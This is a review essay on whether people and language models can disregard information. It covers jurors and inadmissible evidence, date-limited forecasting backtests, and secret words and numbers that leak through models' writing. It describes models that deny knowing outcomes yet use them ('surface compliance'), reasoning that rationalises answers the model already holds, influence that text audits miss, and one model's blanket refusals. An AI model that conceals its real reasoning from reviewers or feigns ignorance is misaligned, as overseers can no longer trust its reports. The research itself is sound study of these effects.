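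In Study 3, participants first said whether they would use the correct answer to a question if they had it. The researchers then gave the answer to some of them, chosen at random. Knowing the answer changed predictions only among people who had said they would use it.

Study 4, with 571 participants, returned to Kassin and Sommers's murder trial, in which the judge tells jurors to disregard a recorded phone call. Dietvorst and Simonsohn replicated the finding that jurors are more likely to convict when the judge's reason is a missing warrant than when it is the recording's poor quality. A statistical analysis suggested that the jurors' desire to use the call explained the difference. In another version, the judge explained what would follow if courts allowed searches without warrants, and fewer jurors voted guilty. The more detailed the explanation, the more likely jurors were to ignore the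 call.

### How far unwillingness goes

Study 3 is the best evidence that people can disregard information when they want to, because people who didn't want the answer showed no sign of being influenced by it. But the researchers could not randomly assign people to want the answer, so those who wanted it may have differed from those who didn't in other ways, such as how much they trusted their own guesses. The answer to a quiz question is also an isolated fact, whereas a confession can change how a juror interprets everything else in the trial. People may therefore be able to ignore quiz answers completely but confessions only in part.

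Study 4 fills one of these gaps because the researchers randomly assigned the judge's explanation. However, the explanation only reduced the impact of the phone call and did not remove it. Some jurors may also have voted not guilty because the explanation made them angry with the police, not because they had set the call aside.

An older experiment also suggests that jurors are unwilling, rather than unable, to disregard evidence. Thompson, Fong and Rosenhan (1981), in *Inadmissible evidence and juror verdicts*, showed 288 mock jurors a videotaped trial. The jurors disregarded inadmissible evidence that pointed to guilt, but inadmissible evidence that pointed to innocence still made them less likely to convict. Both kinds of evidence should be about equally hard to put out of one's mind. But a juror who has learned that a man is probably innocent has an obvious reason not to convict him,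 even if the evidence was inadmissible.

Unwillingness is a less convincing explanation for the judges in Wistrich and colleagues' study who excluded the plaintiff's talk with his lawyer but still let it influence them. They may privately have wanted to stop a dishonest man from winning, but they had just chosen not to admit the evidence. Engel and colleagues' 50-cent bonus gave mock jurors a direct reason to try to disregard the wiretap, and it didn't eliminate the wiretap's effect either, although fifty cents is a small reward for someone who feels they are letting a thief go free.

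The two kinds of explanation are compatible. Unwillingness best explains why the same evidence influences people much more when it is excluded for one reason than for another, and the story model best explains the influence that remains even when people don't want to use the information.

### What helps

Giving a reason often helps. *Brain Lessons Limiting Instructions* (2025) cites the meta-analysis by Steblay and colleagues as showing that general instructions work worst when given without a reason. But the reason has to persuade jurors, and a correct statement of the law may not. In Pickel's *Inducing Jurors to Disregard Inadmissible Evidence* (1995), college students listened to a theft trial in which the judge excluded a piece of evidence, with or without explaining the legal basis. The explanation made no difference when the evidence was hearsay (a second-hand report of what someone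 said), and it backfired when the evidence was a prior conviction.

A third experiment in the same paper suggested why. Participants had different views about how fair it was to use the two kinds of evidence. Presumably many saw nothing unfair in considering a criminal record, so they learned from a legal explanation only that the law differed from their own view. This might also be why Engel and colleagues' instruction about the defendant's constitutional rights did no better than a plain one. Jurors learned from it that the police had broken a rule, but not why they should care about the rule, which Dietvorst and Simonsohn's judge did explain.

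Making jurors suspicious of why information was presented can work even better. Steven Fein and colleagues (1997) ran two studies of this, which Sandberg and colleagues summarise. In one, jurors read a newspaper article in which the defence lawyer questioned the press's motives for printing incriminating information. In the other, the lawyer objected to inadmissible testimony by questioning why the prosecutor had introduced it. Both times, the verdicts resembled those of jurors who had never encountered the information. A judge can't use this method, because questioning one side's motives would make the judge look biased. A lawyer could also abuse it by casting suspicion on honest evidence.

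Deliberation seems to help too. In a 1994 experiment on Sklansky's list, an instruction to disregard police testimony appeared to work completely for jurors who discussed the case and only partly for those who didn't. Jurors who talk through a case can remind each other what to disregard.

Some evidence is harder to ignore, whatever the judge says. In *Jurors' Responses to Unusual Inadmissible Evidence*, Pickel, Karam and Warner (2009) ran two experiments with a recorded theft trial in which inadmissible testimony contained either neutral or unusual details. Jurors ignored the neutral testimony but not the unusual testimony. They seem to have been unable, rather than unwilling, to ignore it, unless the unusual details also made the testimony more convincing.

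### Cannot, will not and overcorrects

Some jurors overcorrect when they try to disregard evidence. In *On the Many Impacts of Inadmissible Testimony*, Sommers and Kassin (2001) again varied why a judge excluded a wiretap, and also measured need for cognition, which is roughly how much a person enjoys thinking hard. Only jurors high in this trait disregarded the wiretap when it was excluded as unreliable but still used it when it was excluded as illegal. In the unreliable case, these jurors also thought the defendant less likely to be guilty than did jurors who had never heard of the wiretap.

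Overcorrection is an easy mistake for a conscientious person to make, because people often can't tell how much a piece of information has influenced them. A juror who wants to cancel that influence has to guess how much to adjust, and may adjust too much.

The remedy depends on which of these problems jurors have. Jurors who refuse to disregard the evidence need a reason they accept, and a sterner order without one may provoke them. Jurors who overcorrect have already accepted the instruction, so making it more forceful is likely to worsen their error. They would do better with some idea of how the case looks without the evidence.

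Both kinds of juror may sit on the same jury, and their opposite errors can cancel out in an average conviction rate. One way to tell them apart is to ask people beforehand whether they would use the information, as Dietvorst and Simonsohn did.

If jurors are willing to disregard evidence but can't, a better argument for disregarding it will help little. Instructing them promptly may help, if the evidence hasn't yet affected how they see the rest of the case. Otherwise, the court has to keep the evidence from them in the first place.

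## Telling a model to ignore facts it learned in training

A language model stores the facts it learned in training in its weights, so a user cannot withhold them from the model and can only instruct it to ignore them.

Researchers tell a model to ignore facts it learned in training when they want to measure how well it predicts the future. Waiting for real events takes months or years, so they run a backtest, in which they ask the model about past events as if these hadn't happened yet and compare its forecasts with the outcomes. Investors test trading methods the same way. But a model trained in 2025 has already read how Nvidia's shares moved between 2010 and 2020, as Li, Wang and Ma point out in *Summoning the Oracle to Slay It* (2026). The few months since its training ended are too short to test a trading method reliably.

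One way around this is to train models only on text from before a chosen date, but such models are still small. It is much cheaper to tell an ordinary model to use only what was known before, say, January 2023. Li and colleagues call this simulated ignorance. A model has true ignorance of an event if its training ended before the event happened. Below, the training cutoff is the date when a model's training text ends, and the date limit is the earlier date that the instruction sets.

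### Scoring a forecast

Li and colleagues measured forecasts with the Brier score, the squared difference between the probability a forecaster gives and what happened:

$$B = (p - y)^2$$

Here *p* is the probability, and *y* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better, and a forecaster who always says 50% gets 0.25.

One of the questions was whether any new country would join NATO in 2023. Finland did, so *y* is 1. If a model without this information gives a probability of 60%, its score is (0.6 − 1)², or 0.16. A model that learned in training that Finland joined, and gives 100%, scores 0, the best possible score.

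Suppose a model partly remembers the outcome and says 80%. Its forecast has moved halfway from 60% to the truth, but its score is 0.04, which is three-quarters less error than at 60%. Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, give the general rule that a forecast that moves a fraction *w* of the way to the outcome gets *w*(2 − *w*) of the benefit of knowing it. An instruction can therefore make a model's forecasts much less confident and still leave most of its unfair advantage.

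### Nine models and 477 questions

Li and colleagues took 477 yes-or-no questions from tournaments on the forecasting site Metaculus. For 201 of them, the outcome came before the earliest training cutoff of the nine models tested, so every model had probably been trained on the answers. The outcomes of the other 276 came after the latest cutoff, so none of the models could have been trained on them. Each model answered each question three times, and the researchers averaged the results.

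They tested prompts with and without a date limit of 1 January 2023, which was before any of the outcomes, and asked for a forecast either straight away or after written reasoning. This gave four versions of the prompt. If the date limit worked perfectly, the models would forecast the earlier questions no better than the later ones.

When the models answered straight away, the date limit closed 48% of the gap overall, but 91% on business questions and only 33% on geopolitics. The remaining gaps were 0.010 for business and 0.111 for geopolitics, which implies original gaps of about 0.11 and 0.17, so the business gap was not tiny to begin with. Li and colleagues suspect that knowledge of elections and wars is harder to suppress because the training text covers them so heavily.

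Asking the models for written reasoning changed little with the date limit in place. Without the limit, it made forecasts worse on questions the models had seen, perhaps because it interrupted direct recall of the outcome, and better on questions they hadn't seen.

### Clean reasoning and leaked knowledge

Later information sometimes visibly leaked into a model's response. On the NATO question, Gemini 2.5 Flash listed the Turkish and Hungarian votes to admit the new member, then answered 100%. But such slips were rare. With the date limit, the written reasoning of the six ordinary models was 98.2% free of references to later events, compared with 98.8% for the three models trained specifically for reasoning. GPT-4o checked the reasoning, and its verdicts agreed with human reviewers' on 94% of a sample of 36.

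A single forecast tells us very little about whether a model is ignoring what it learned in training. Asked whether Russia and Ukraine would have a lasting ceasefire by January 2024, Gemini 2.5 Pro reasoned that history suggested a starting estimate of 10–20%, then settled on 4%. There was no ceasefire. Memory of the outcome may have lowered the estimate, but a forecaster who didn't know the outcome could also have said 4%. The effect of remembered facts is visible only in the average score over many forecasts.

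The remaining gap was larger for the reasoning models than for the others (0.086 versus 0.064). When the prompt asked for written reasoning, the gaps were 0.097 and 0.067. Li and colleagues attribute the difference to reinforcement learning, which rewards a model both for correct answers and for reasoning that follows instructions. This may teach the model to build an acceptable argument for an answer it already has, but they didn't test this explanation. The reasoning models may instead have remembered more outcomes, in which case the instruction could have removed just as large a share of the effect. With only three models in one group and six in the other, the difference could also depend on which models were included.

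In *All Leaks Count, Some Count More*, Zhang, Chen and Stadie (2026) split models' written reasoning into single claims, worked out when each claim could first have been known, and estimated how much each one moved the forecast. When the prompt set only a date limit, claims that could only have been known later accounted for 5.2% of the reasoning's estimated effect on the forecast for Qwen3.5-35B, 2.7% for Kimi-K2.5 and 1.0% for Claude Sonnet 4. On questions whose outcomes the models couldn't have known, the figures were 0.2% to 0.6%.

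When Qwen reviewed and corrected its own reasoning, its leakage figure fell from 5.2% to 1.6%, but its accuracy only fell from 80.5% to 79.9%. The leaked claims may never have helped much, or the model may still have relied on knowledge it no longer wrote down, which an audit of the text can't detect.

### Were the later questions harder?

The 48% figure depends on the two sets of questions being equally hard. If events after the training cutoffs were less predictable, models would score worse on them even with no leak.

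Li and colleagues first used human forecasts to check whether one set of questions was harder than the other. Metaculus users' forecasts from the first two weeks of each question scored 0.232 on the earlier set and 0.243 on the later one, so people found them about equally hard. The models averaged 0.11 on the earlier set and 0.24 on the later one.

They then compared two models with different training cutoffs on the same questions from the last quarter of 2024. DeepSeek-V3.2's training covered roughly that period, while GPT-5.1's had ended in September. DeepSeek scored 0.136 and GPT-5.1 scored 0.204 (lower is better). On questions that neither model could have seen, DeepSeek did slightly worse (0.23 against 0.21), so it isn't a better forecaster in general. Each model's scores also worsened sharply at its own training cutoff, not at a shared date.

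This is good evidence that difficulty doesn't explain the whole gap, but one pair of models can't show how much of the gap comes from remembered outcomes. The paper doesn't report the number of questions in the comparison or a margin of error. DeepSeek's training data also covered three or four more months of news, which could have improved its forecasts even if it remembered no outcomes.

Models can have a large advantage on older questions even when they couldn't have remembered the answers. Zhang and Stadie tested five leading models only on questions whose outcomes came after their training cutoffs, and four of the five still did significantly better on the older half, by 0.044 to 0.061. The gaps that Li and colleagues found after the instruction are not much bigger. *Evaluating LLM Trading Agents* (2026) similarly notes that a financial method may do worse after the training cutoff because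 the market has changed.

The distinction matters less for judging whether a model followed the instruction. The date limit ruled out everything after January 2023, so a model that used news from October 2024 failed to disregard it, whether or not it remembered the outcome. By the same standard, the "truly ignorant" models were only partly ignorant. They had no information about the outcomes, but they still had information about most of 2023 and 2024. In one of the paper's examples of true ignorance, Gemini 2.5 Pro cited a report dated 25 November 2024, nearly two years past the limit.

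The leak is therefore well established, but the 48% is a rough estimate that could be improved by testing several pairs of closely matched models. Zhang and Stadie made one such comparison, between forecasts from the newer GPT-5.5 and forecasts that GPT-5-Mini and GPT-5.1 had made before the outcomes were known. GPT-5.5 had an advantage of 0.078 that disappeared at its training cutoff. A looser comparison, covering GPT-5.5 and three other models, found no significant drop for any model, but it could easily have missed effects below 0.05. Both comparisons measure how much memory inflates a score, but not how much of that inflation an instruction removes.

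### Direct facts, old meanings and changed histories

Average forecasting scores don't show which kinds of knowledge a date limit can suppress. *Can Prompts Rewind Time for LLMs?* separates three kinds, using questions that its researchers mostly generated with GPT-4o and then checked by hand:

- The factual test has 675 questions about things that have changed, such as who the US president is. With a limit in 2022, the right answer is Joe Biden.
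- The semantic test has 303 words with new meanings. With a limit around 2010, "TikTok" should be the sound of a clock, not a video app.
- The counterfactual test has 689 questions in which a later event changed the answer without appearing in the question, like the one about the Tokyo Olympics and the pandemic.

In the main experiment, the three models succeeded about 70% of the time on the semantic test, between their 82.5% on direct questions and 19.2% on indirect ones. The researchers then compared two of them with two reasoning models. Averaging over two wordings of the instruction gives these rates:

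| Model | Factual | Semantic | Counterfactual |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 79% | 57% | 14% |
| GPT-4o | 86% | 72% | 17% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning) | 84% | 67% | 71% |
| OpenAI o3 (reasoning) | 89% | 59% | 51% |

The semantic scores are generous, because a definition counts as a success if it moves at all towards the old meaning.

Reasoning models do far better on the counterfactual test, even though they leak more in forecasts. Both findings can hold because the tasks are different. In the counterfactual test, a model can work out from the Olympics' four-year cycle that the answer is "2020" while still having full access to what it knows about the pandemic. It can't work out a forecast this way, because it would have to estimate how uncertain it would have been without knowing the outcome, and people who know an outcome are bad at that too. A high counterfactual score may therefore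 show only that a model can reconstruct what someone in 2018 would have said, not that it can forecast as that person would have.

### Recalling the limit before answering

Asai, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?*, tried to improve on the plain instruction by having the model write a little before it answers. Their best method overall has four steps:

1. The prompt sets the date limit.
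2. The model restates the limit in one short sentence, which the researchers call Self-Recall.
3. In another short sentence, it recalls facts that bear on the question and were known by then, with their years. This is Question-Recall.
4. It answers.

For the Tokyo question, the model might write that its knowledge ends in 2018, then that Tokyo won the right in 2013 to host the 2020 Games. These statements are meant to steer which facts the model uses, without a long chain of reasoning that might bring up the pandemic.

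On the counterfactual test, the two recall steps helped all three models, while the familiar instruction to think step by step hurt two of them badly:

| Model | Date limit only | With "think step by step" | With both recall steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 39.0% | 32.6% | 58.6% |
| GPT-4o | 50.5% | 25.1% | 66.4% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 61.6% | 61.2% | 70.2% |

These rates count only answers that are correct under the limit as successes. The gains were smaller on the other tests. They ranged from 0.3 to 4.3 percentage points on the semantic test, and gpt-oss-120b did slightly worse on the factual test with both steps than with the plain limit.

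We can compare the columns with each other, but not with the earlier study. On the looser measure, which counts any change of answer, GPT-4o scored 56.7% here with the plain limit and 14.4% with the same instruction in *Can Prompts Rewind Time for LLMs?* Asai and colleagues kept only questions that every model answered correctly without a limit, which may explain part of the difference. The choice of questions seems to matter more than the recall steps.

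The paper also introduces a test built from 900 historical events, 100 from each century since the thirteenth. Each question asks whether an event ever occurred, with the limit set zero to nine years before the event. The recall steps raised Llama-3.3-70B's average success rate from 72.0% to 89.5%. However, the correct answer under a limit is always "no", so a prompt that just made the model say "no" more often would also score well. A fairer test would include events from before the limit, which the model should still acknowledge.

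Asai and colleagues note that they tested only prompts, not further training, and only in English. They also didn't test forecasts, so it is unknown whether the recall steps would narrow the gap that Li and colleagues measured.

### Financial backtests and newer models

Where the instruction appears can matter a great deal. In *The Memorization Problem*, Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu (2025) asked GPT-4o for US economic growth in each quarter from 1990 to 2023 and told it not to use any information from after 2010. When this limit appeared only in the system prompt, the model's estimates fell on the correct side of 2.5% growth in 98% of the quarters after 2010, the same rate as for earlier quarters, compared with 40% of the quarters after its real training cutoff.

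When the user's message repeated the limit, GPT-4o refused to answer for 38 of the 51 later quarters and answered 69% of the rest correctly. This is closer to obedience, but refusing to answer still isn't the same as disregarding the facts, since an economist in 2010 could have guessed about 2015.

Lopez-Lira and colleagues argue that even a large drop in accuracy would prove little. The model might be unable to retrieve the later facts, might have learned to hide them, or might be imitating a poor forecaster, and all three could produce the same answers. For disregard, it doesn't matter which is true as long as the answers match those of the ignorant counterpart, which here is the same model trained only on text up to 2010. But nobody has that model to compare with.

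Knowledge that a model has been told to ignore can also make its answers worse. *Total Recall?* (Crane, Karra and Soto, 2025) found suggestive evidence that figures for later quarters influenced Claude 3.5 Sonnet's estimates of economic growth in a given quarter, even when the model was told to ignore later information.

Qian, Wang and colleagues (*LLMs Don't Know What They Know*, 2026) ran a larger test in October 2026, with 2,226 US share prices, economic statistics and interest-rate decisions. Models chose between possible values and said whether they already knew the outcome or were predicting it. The researchers then repeated the questions, telling the models to assume it was the end of the month before and answer as they would have then. They scored accuracy only on facts that a model couldn't get right by simple tricks such as repeating the previous month's value. Guessing would be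 right about 27% of the time on these facts.

| Model | Said it knew the outcome | Chose the correct value |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 39% → 1% | 76% → 75% |
| GPT-4o | 33% → 4% | 43% → 44% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 63% → 0% | 41% → 41% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 37% → 46% | 44% → 43% |

For three of the four models, setting a past date almost eliminated claims to know the answer but didn't change accuracy. With the date set to 31 December 2020, for instance, GPT-5 denied knowing Intel's share price at the end of January 2021, then "predicted" the correct one, $55.51. This is almost entirely surface compliance. However, the models were told only to answer as of a past date, not to ignore what they had learned since, which may partly explain why the instruction had so much less effect than the date limit in the forecasting study.

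Naming a date may even prompt a model to use its knowledge of later events. *HindsightBench* (Jia, 2026) gave 15 models monthly summaries of the US economy, containing only figures published by that month, and asked which way markets would move. All six of the 2026 models were more pessimistic about crisis months, relative to calm ones, when the summaries included the date than when they didn't. The effect wasn't clear in any of the three 2024 models for which Jia could measure it. When Jia put false dates on the figures, the newer models' pessimism followed the date. These prompts didn't tell the models to ignore anything, but an instruction that begins "assume it is September 2008" contains the same cue.

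## Telling a model to suppress something in its prompt

When a fact is in the prompt, researchers can compare the model's answers with and without it. They can also examine the activations to see whether the model still represents a fact it was told to suppress. Most of these experiments test instructions to hide a fact, such as "do not mention" or "do not reveal", and only a few test instructions not to use it.

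### The forbidden word inside the model

Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, asked several Claude models to copy out a sentence while thinking about an unrelated word, such as "aquariums", and in another version of the prompt told them not to think about the word. The models had to write the same sentence both times, so the relevant difference was in their activations.

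To measure how strongly a model represents aquariums, we first need to know what aquariums look like in its activations. A model processes text in a series of stages called layers, and at each layer it computes a long list of numbers for every word or part of a word. Lindsey recorded these numbers while the model processed a prompt about a concept, then subtracted the numbers it computed for a control prompt. The result is a concept vector, which we can picture as an arrow pointing in the concept's direction. Lindsey then compared this arrow with the activations on the copied sentence, using cosine similarity:

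$$\text{similarity} = \frac{a \cdot v}{\lVert a \rVert \, \lVert v \rVert}$$

Here *a* is the activations and *v* is the concept vector. The similarity is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. For example, if each vector had two numbers instead of thousands and the concept vector were (1, 0), activations of (3, 4) would score 0.6 and activations of (0, 5) would score 0. Lindsey also calculated the activations' similarity to the vectors for unrelated words, which gives a baseline for a concept nobody has mentioned.

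On average, every model represented the word more strongly when told to think about it than when told not to. But in most models, the word still scored above the baseline when the prompt said not to think about it. Offering a reward for thinking about the word worked about as well as an instruction. Sentences that merely contained a negative, such as "There is no such thing as aquariums", had a much weaker effect or none, so a negative near the word does not fully explain the difference.

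In the older Claude 3 models, the word's score was still above the baseline at the last layer, just before the model produces its next word. In Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 it had fallen to the baseline by then, and Lindsey concludes that the word had effectively no influence on the output. That is plausible for copying, where only one next word is right. In freer writing, a concept active in the middle layers could affect the choice of word and then fade, so a baseline score at the last layer doesn't rule out influence.

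*Did I See It or Think It?* (2026) describes a similar result in a model that processes images as well as text. While the model wrote a fixed caption, its representation of an object was stronger after an instruction to imagine the object than after an instruction not to think about it. This held for 95–99% of the objects, at least in the later layers.

None of this shows that models can control their activations at will. Both versions of the prompt name the word, and the model may simply process "think about aquariums" differently from "don't think about aquariums". *In-Context Neurofeedback* (Aoki, Takatsuki and colleagues, 2026) tested control more strictly by not naming the target. The models repeated a fixed sentence 50 times and after each attempt received a score based on their activations, without being told what the score rewarded. Across four models and three sets of sentences,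 the researchers found no reliable control.

### Two papers on white bears

Two papers test whether language models show the white-bear effect, in which trying to suppress a thought brings it to mind. Ramnauth and Scassellati (2026), in *The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models*, used probes, which are small classifiers trained to tell from the activations whether a prompt evokes a concept. They wrote 136 prompts covering 17 concepts, such as a request to describe an arctic environment. They then added nothing, asked the model to include a white bear, or told it not to mention one. In one version the ban described the animal as a large white mammal living in arctic regions, so that the probe couldn't just react to the name. These are the average probe scores for that version, from 0 to 1:

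| Model | Concept absent | Ban on the concept | Request to include it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.14 | 0.55 | 0.77 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.09 | 0.46 | 0.55 |
| Gemma 7B | 0.13 | 0.54 | 0.71 |

A concept is therefore much easier to detect when the prompt bans it than when the prompt doesn't mention it. But the scores are averages over the whole text, which appears to include the prompt, so the probe may partly be detecting the words of the ban. Lindsey's measurements cover only the copied sentence, so they are better evidence that a forbidden concept stays active while the model writes.

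Ramnauth and Scassellati found only weak signs that the banned concept affected the writing. On a scale of similarity in meaning, responses scored 0.275 when the prompt didn't mention the concept, 0.284 after a ban and 0.395 after a request to include it. But a ban on something unrelated, such as flowers, raised the score more, to 0.299. The comparison is also slightly unfair because the researchers dropped responses that broke the ban but kept responses in the other groups that named the concept.

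*Don't Think of the White Bear* (Mann, Saxena and colleagues, 2025) reports what looks like the opposite result, that banning a word makes it more likely. The prompts introduced a topic such as farm animals, included the instruction "Do not mention sheep", and continued with up to about a thousand words or word fragments of distracting text. The researchers then measured the probability that the next word would be "sheep". In eight of nine openly available models, this probability was much higher soon after the ban than after the longest distracting texts. The ninth, GPT-OSS-20B, showed little or no such effect.

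They call this ironic rebound, after the effect in people, but it may happen simply because language models tend to repeat recent words. "Sheep" may be likely soon after "Do not mention sheep" because it has just appeared. To isolate the effect of the ban, we would need a prompt that mentions sheep just as recently without banning them. According to the paper's abstract, longer distracting text makes the rebound stronger, but the detailed results show the opposite. In all eight models, the effect had fallen to half its peak within the shortest quarter of the distracting texts. The models didn't write anything in this experiment, so we don't know whether they would have mentioned sheep.

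The two papers make different comparisons, so their results don't really conflict. Ramnauth and Scassellati compared a ban with a request to include the concept, and found that the ban usually left the concept weaker. They note that this is not the full white-bear effect, which would require the ban to make the concept stronger. Mann and colleagues compared a recent ban with a distant one. Both results could occur if a ban introduces the concept and the model then partly counteracts it. Mann and colleagues found some direct evidence of these opposing effects when they disabled attention heads, the parts of Llama 3 8B that carry information forward from earlier text. About 27% of the heads raised the banned word's probability and 30% lowered it.

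If nothing else in the prompt mentions a concept, leaving it out works better than forbidding it. This doesn't help the woman with multiple sclerosis, because her assistant already has her diagnosis in its notes. For her, naming the illness again in an instruction probably makes little difference.

### A secret word in a story

*Can You Keep a Secret?* (Holtzman and West, 2026) tests whether a suppressed word affects what models write. Holtzman and West gave seven models a secret word, such as "violin" or "patience", and asked for a short story. The same model then read two stories written with different secrets and had to pick the one that matched a given word. Guessing would be right 50% of the time.

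The secret word itself never appeared in a story. Yet Claude Opus 4.6, with the secret "lighthouse", wrote about an old man climbing a spiral staircase to polish a great lens. These are the success rates under two different instructions:

| Model | "Do not mention or hint at it" | "Actively avoid" anything associated with it |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 79.3% | 26.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.1% | 25.0% |
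| DeepSeek V3.2 | 77.6% | 47.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 70.5% | 26.0% |
| Grok 4 | 63.9% | 30.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 44.6% | 21.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.9% | 8.8% |

Holtzman and West also gave five of the models a word without telling them to keep it secret. The success rate was then 97–100% for every model except Opus. The first instruction lowered the rate by 20 to 27 percentage points for Llama, DeepSeek and Sonnet, which removed about 40% to 60% of the amount above chance (50%). Opus's rate was 78% with or without the instruction. GPT-5.4's rate fell from 49 points above chance to 8 points below, so the instruction removed about 116% of the amount above chance, a slight overcorrection.

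A rate below 50% means the reader tends to choose the wrong story, because the right one looks less like the secret than a story written with another word in mind. Under the first instruction, only GPT-5.4 and Gemini wrote away from the secret, while the other five models still wrote towards it. Under the stronger instruction, nearly every model wrote away from it. When hiding "patience", for example, Opus wrote about a man who smashes a plate and speeds down a highway. For GPT-5.4, the reader chose the wrong story 91% of the time, so reversing the reader's answers would have made them right equally often.

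Sonnet's stories are an especially clear example of how avoiding a secret word can reveal it. Under the stronger instruction, 10 or 11 of its 15 stories were about a lighthouse, including those written when the secret was "copper" or "entropy". When the secret was "lighthouse", Sonnet wrote about a hospital waiting room. Someone who knew that Sonnet usually wrote about lighthouses could guess the secret from this change.

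The stronger instruction still made the secret word harder to identify. When the reader had to name the word without being given options, the reader succeeded in 45 of 210 attempts under the first instruction and 2 of 210 under the stronger one. That is a large improvement for someone who only wants to stop a reader from learning a secret. But the stories still differed from what the model would have written without the secret, so the instruction failed by the standard of the ignorant counterpart.

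Leakage also depended on how much choice the task left open. Short jokes leaked nothing, largely because the models told the same few jokes whatever the secret was. Opus told the joke about why scientists don't trust atoms for 11 of the 15 secret words. Small models leaked nothing in their stories either, while the largest Llama 3 model tested reached 84%. Larger models may draw more on everything in the prompt, including what they are supposed to leave out.

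In another version, the prompt told the model not to mention the secret and to focus on a second word instead. This decoy sometimes helped. With Llama 4, the rate at which readers identified the secret fell to 51%, about chance, but they could now identify the decoy 71% of the time. The decoy helped less with DeepSeek and Opus, and it did not redirect Sonnet.

### How avoiding a number reveals it

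Avoidance is easier to measure in numbers than in stories, because we can count how often a model writes each digit. Suppose a model must keep the digit 7 secret, and somebody asks it for 50 random digits. If it had no secret and chose evenly, it would write each digit about five times, and the chance of leaving out any particular digit would be 0.9^50, or about 0.5%. So if 7 is the only digit missing, we have good reason to suspect that it is the secret.

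Fairoze, Mangaokar and colleagues (2026), in *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models*, measured avoidance in a similar way:

$$\text{suppression} = 1 - \frac{\text{how often the model writes the secret number}}{\text{how often it would by even chance}}$$

If the model never writes 7, suppression is 1. If it writes one 7 in 50 digits, suppression is 1 − 0.02/0.10, or 0.8. If it writes five 7s, suppression is 0. Models don't choose digits evenly even when there is no secret in the prompt, so a missing digit may just be one that the model rarely picks. A fairer baseline would be how often the same model writes 7 when there is no secret in its prompt.

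The researchers told eight commercial models to protect a number, then tested how well a trained classifier could identify it from their answers to harmless requests. Models that avoided the number more also tended to leak it more, with a rank correlation of 0.95. But this correlation mainly reflects the divide between models that leaked and models that barely did. Among the three models the researchers class as leaky in this analysis, the correlation was 0.50, which is almost no evidence of a relationship because a rank correlation between three items can only be 1, 0.5, −0.5 or −1. Claude Opus 4.6 avoided the number slightly less than GPT-5.4 did but leaked it more.

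Better evidence comes from changing the instruction within a single model. The table shows how often the classifier identified a digit of a two-digit secret correctly, where guessing would succeed 10% of the time:

| How the prompt protected the number | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long confidentiality policy | 64% | 62% | 68% |
| Strict rule, with the number at the end | 47% | 49% | 71% |
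| Standard instruction of four sentences | 43% | 42% | 70% |
| "Keep it private" | 5% | 17% | 69% |
| General note in a file of personal details | 4% | 8% | 66% |

For Opus and GPT-5.4, the more forcefully the prompt protected the number, the easier the number was to identify. Gemini avoided the number almost completely under every wording, so its results had little room to change. The classifier was trained only on responses to the standard instruction, so it might have missed different traces left by the shorter ones, but that can't explain why it did better on the long policy than on the standard instruction. A more serious weakness is that each figure is based on only ten secret numbers, so small differences between rows mean little.

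The models avoided only the number they had to protect. When the prompt contained several numbers of the same length, the classifier could identify the others no better than by guessing. Holtzman and West's secret words, by contrast, left the clearest traces when the model was not told to hide them. This is probably because a word like "violin" suggests things to write about, and "Your word is 'violin'" sounds like an invitation to do so. A two-digit number suggests nothing until an instruction singles it out. The same kind of instruction can therefore reduce the influence of one fact and give another an influence it didn't have.

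Avoidance is only part of the explanation. In another test, using real users' requests, Fairoze and colleagues deleted every digit from the responses before analysing them. They could still identify a one-digit secret more often than chance for all six models they tested, and 61% of the time for Opus. The secret must also have affected other features of the responses, such as their length, style or word choice, which a count of missing numbers would not detect.

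### What a reader of the text misses

The same researchers tested whether personal facts leave similar traces. They gave Claude Opus 4.6 different selections from 15 memories about one user and asked it to do ordinary writing tasks. One judge, another language model, checked the results for explicit repetition of a memory. A second judge had been trained on Opus's responses with and without each memory to learn how they differed.

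The reader spotted 8% of the memories that were in the prompt and wrongly reported 2% of those that weren't. The trained judge spotted 64% and wrongly reported about 32%. The gap between the two rates was 5.8 percentage points for the reader and 31.9 for the trained judge. When the trained judge was made as cautious as the reader, it still spotted 14% of the memories.

In one example, Opus wrote an email explaining changes in the user's productivity. The email mentioned four days of leave for court appearances, and both judges noticed that memory. The prompt also said that the user had read two books about adoption. The email didn't mention them, but the trained judge correctly reported that the prompt contained this memory.

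The trained judge raises too many false alarms to prove that a memory influenced any one email. But its advantage across many responses suggests that memories can change the writing without appearing in it. If the model had been asked not to use those memories, this would be surface compliance. Part of the gap may come from memories that Opus paraphrased, since the reader was looking only for explicit repetition. The test also covered only one user profile, so the gap may be larger or smaller with other people's memories.

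### Hiding a fact and not using it

A model can't both hide a number completely and disregard it. If it disregarded the digit 7, it would write 7 as often as it would have without the secret, about five times in 50, but to follow an instruction never to write 7, it has to treat 7 differently from other digits. Similarly, a writer that disregarded the lighthouse secret would still sometimes write about a lighthouse by coincidence. So a trace of avoidance means the model failed to disregard the information, but following the instruction may require that avoidance.

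We also can't judge how much a fact influences a decision by how easily someone can identify it from the output. A model could reject a loan application entirely because of the applicant's race, and nobody could work out her race from the rejection alone. A password that slightly changes a list of random numbers may be easy to detect, even if the change affects nothing that matters.

Peng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating Post-Hoc Rationalization in Reverse Chain-of-Thought Generation*, measured mention and influence separately. They gave a model a question together with its answer and asked it to write out reasoning that led there. Developers use such reasoning to train other models, so it should resemble the work of someone who doesn't yet know the answer. To measure the answer's influence, the researchers calculated how much more certain the model was of each next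 word when it could see the answer:

$$\text{influence} = \text{uncertainty without the answer} - \text{uncertainty with the answer}$$

The score averages this measure over the whole text, scaled so that reasoning written without the answer scores near 0 and a copy of the answer scores near 100. An instruction not to reveal the answer until the end slightly reduced the repetition of its words, from 41.9 to 40.2 on a similar scale, but the answer's influence on the writing rose from 47.5 to 52.5. A more threatening instruction did no better.

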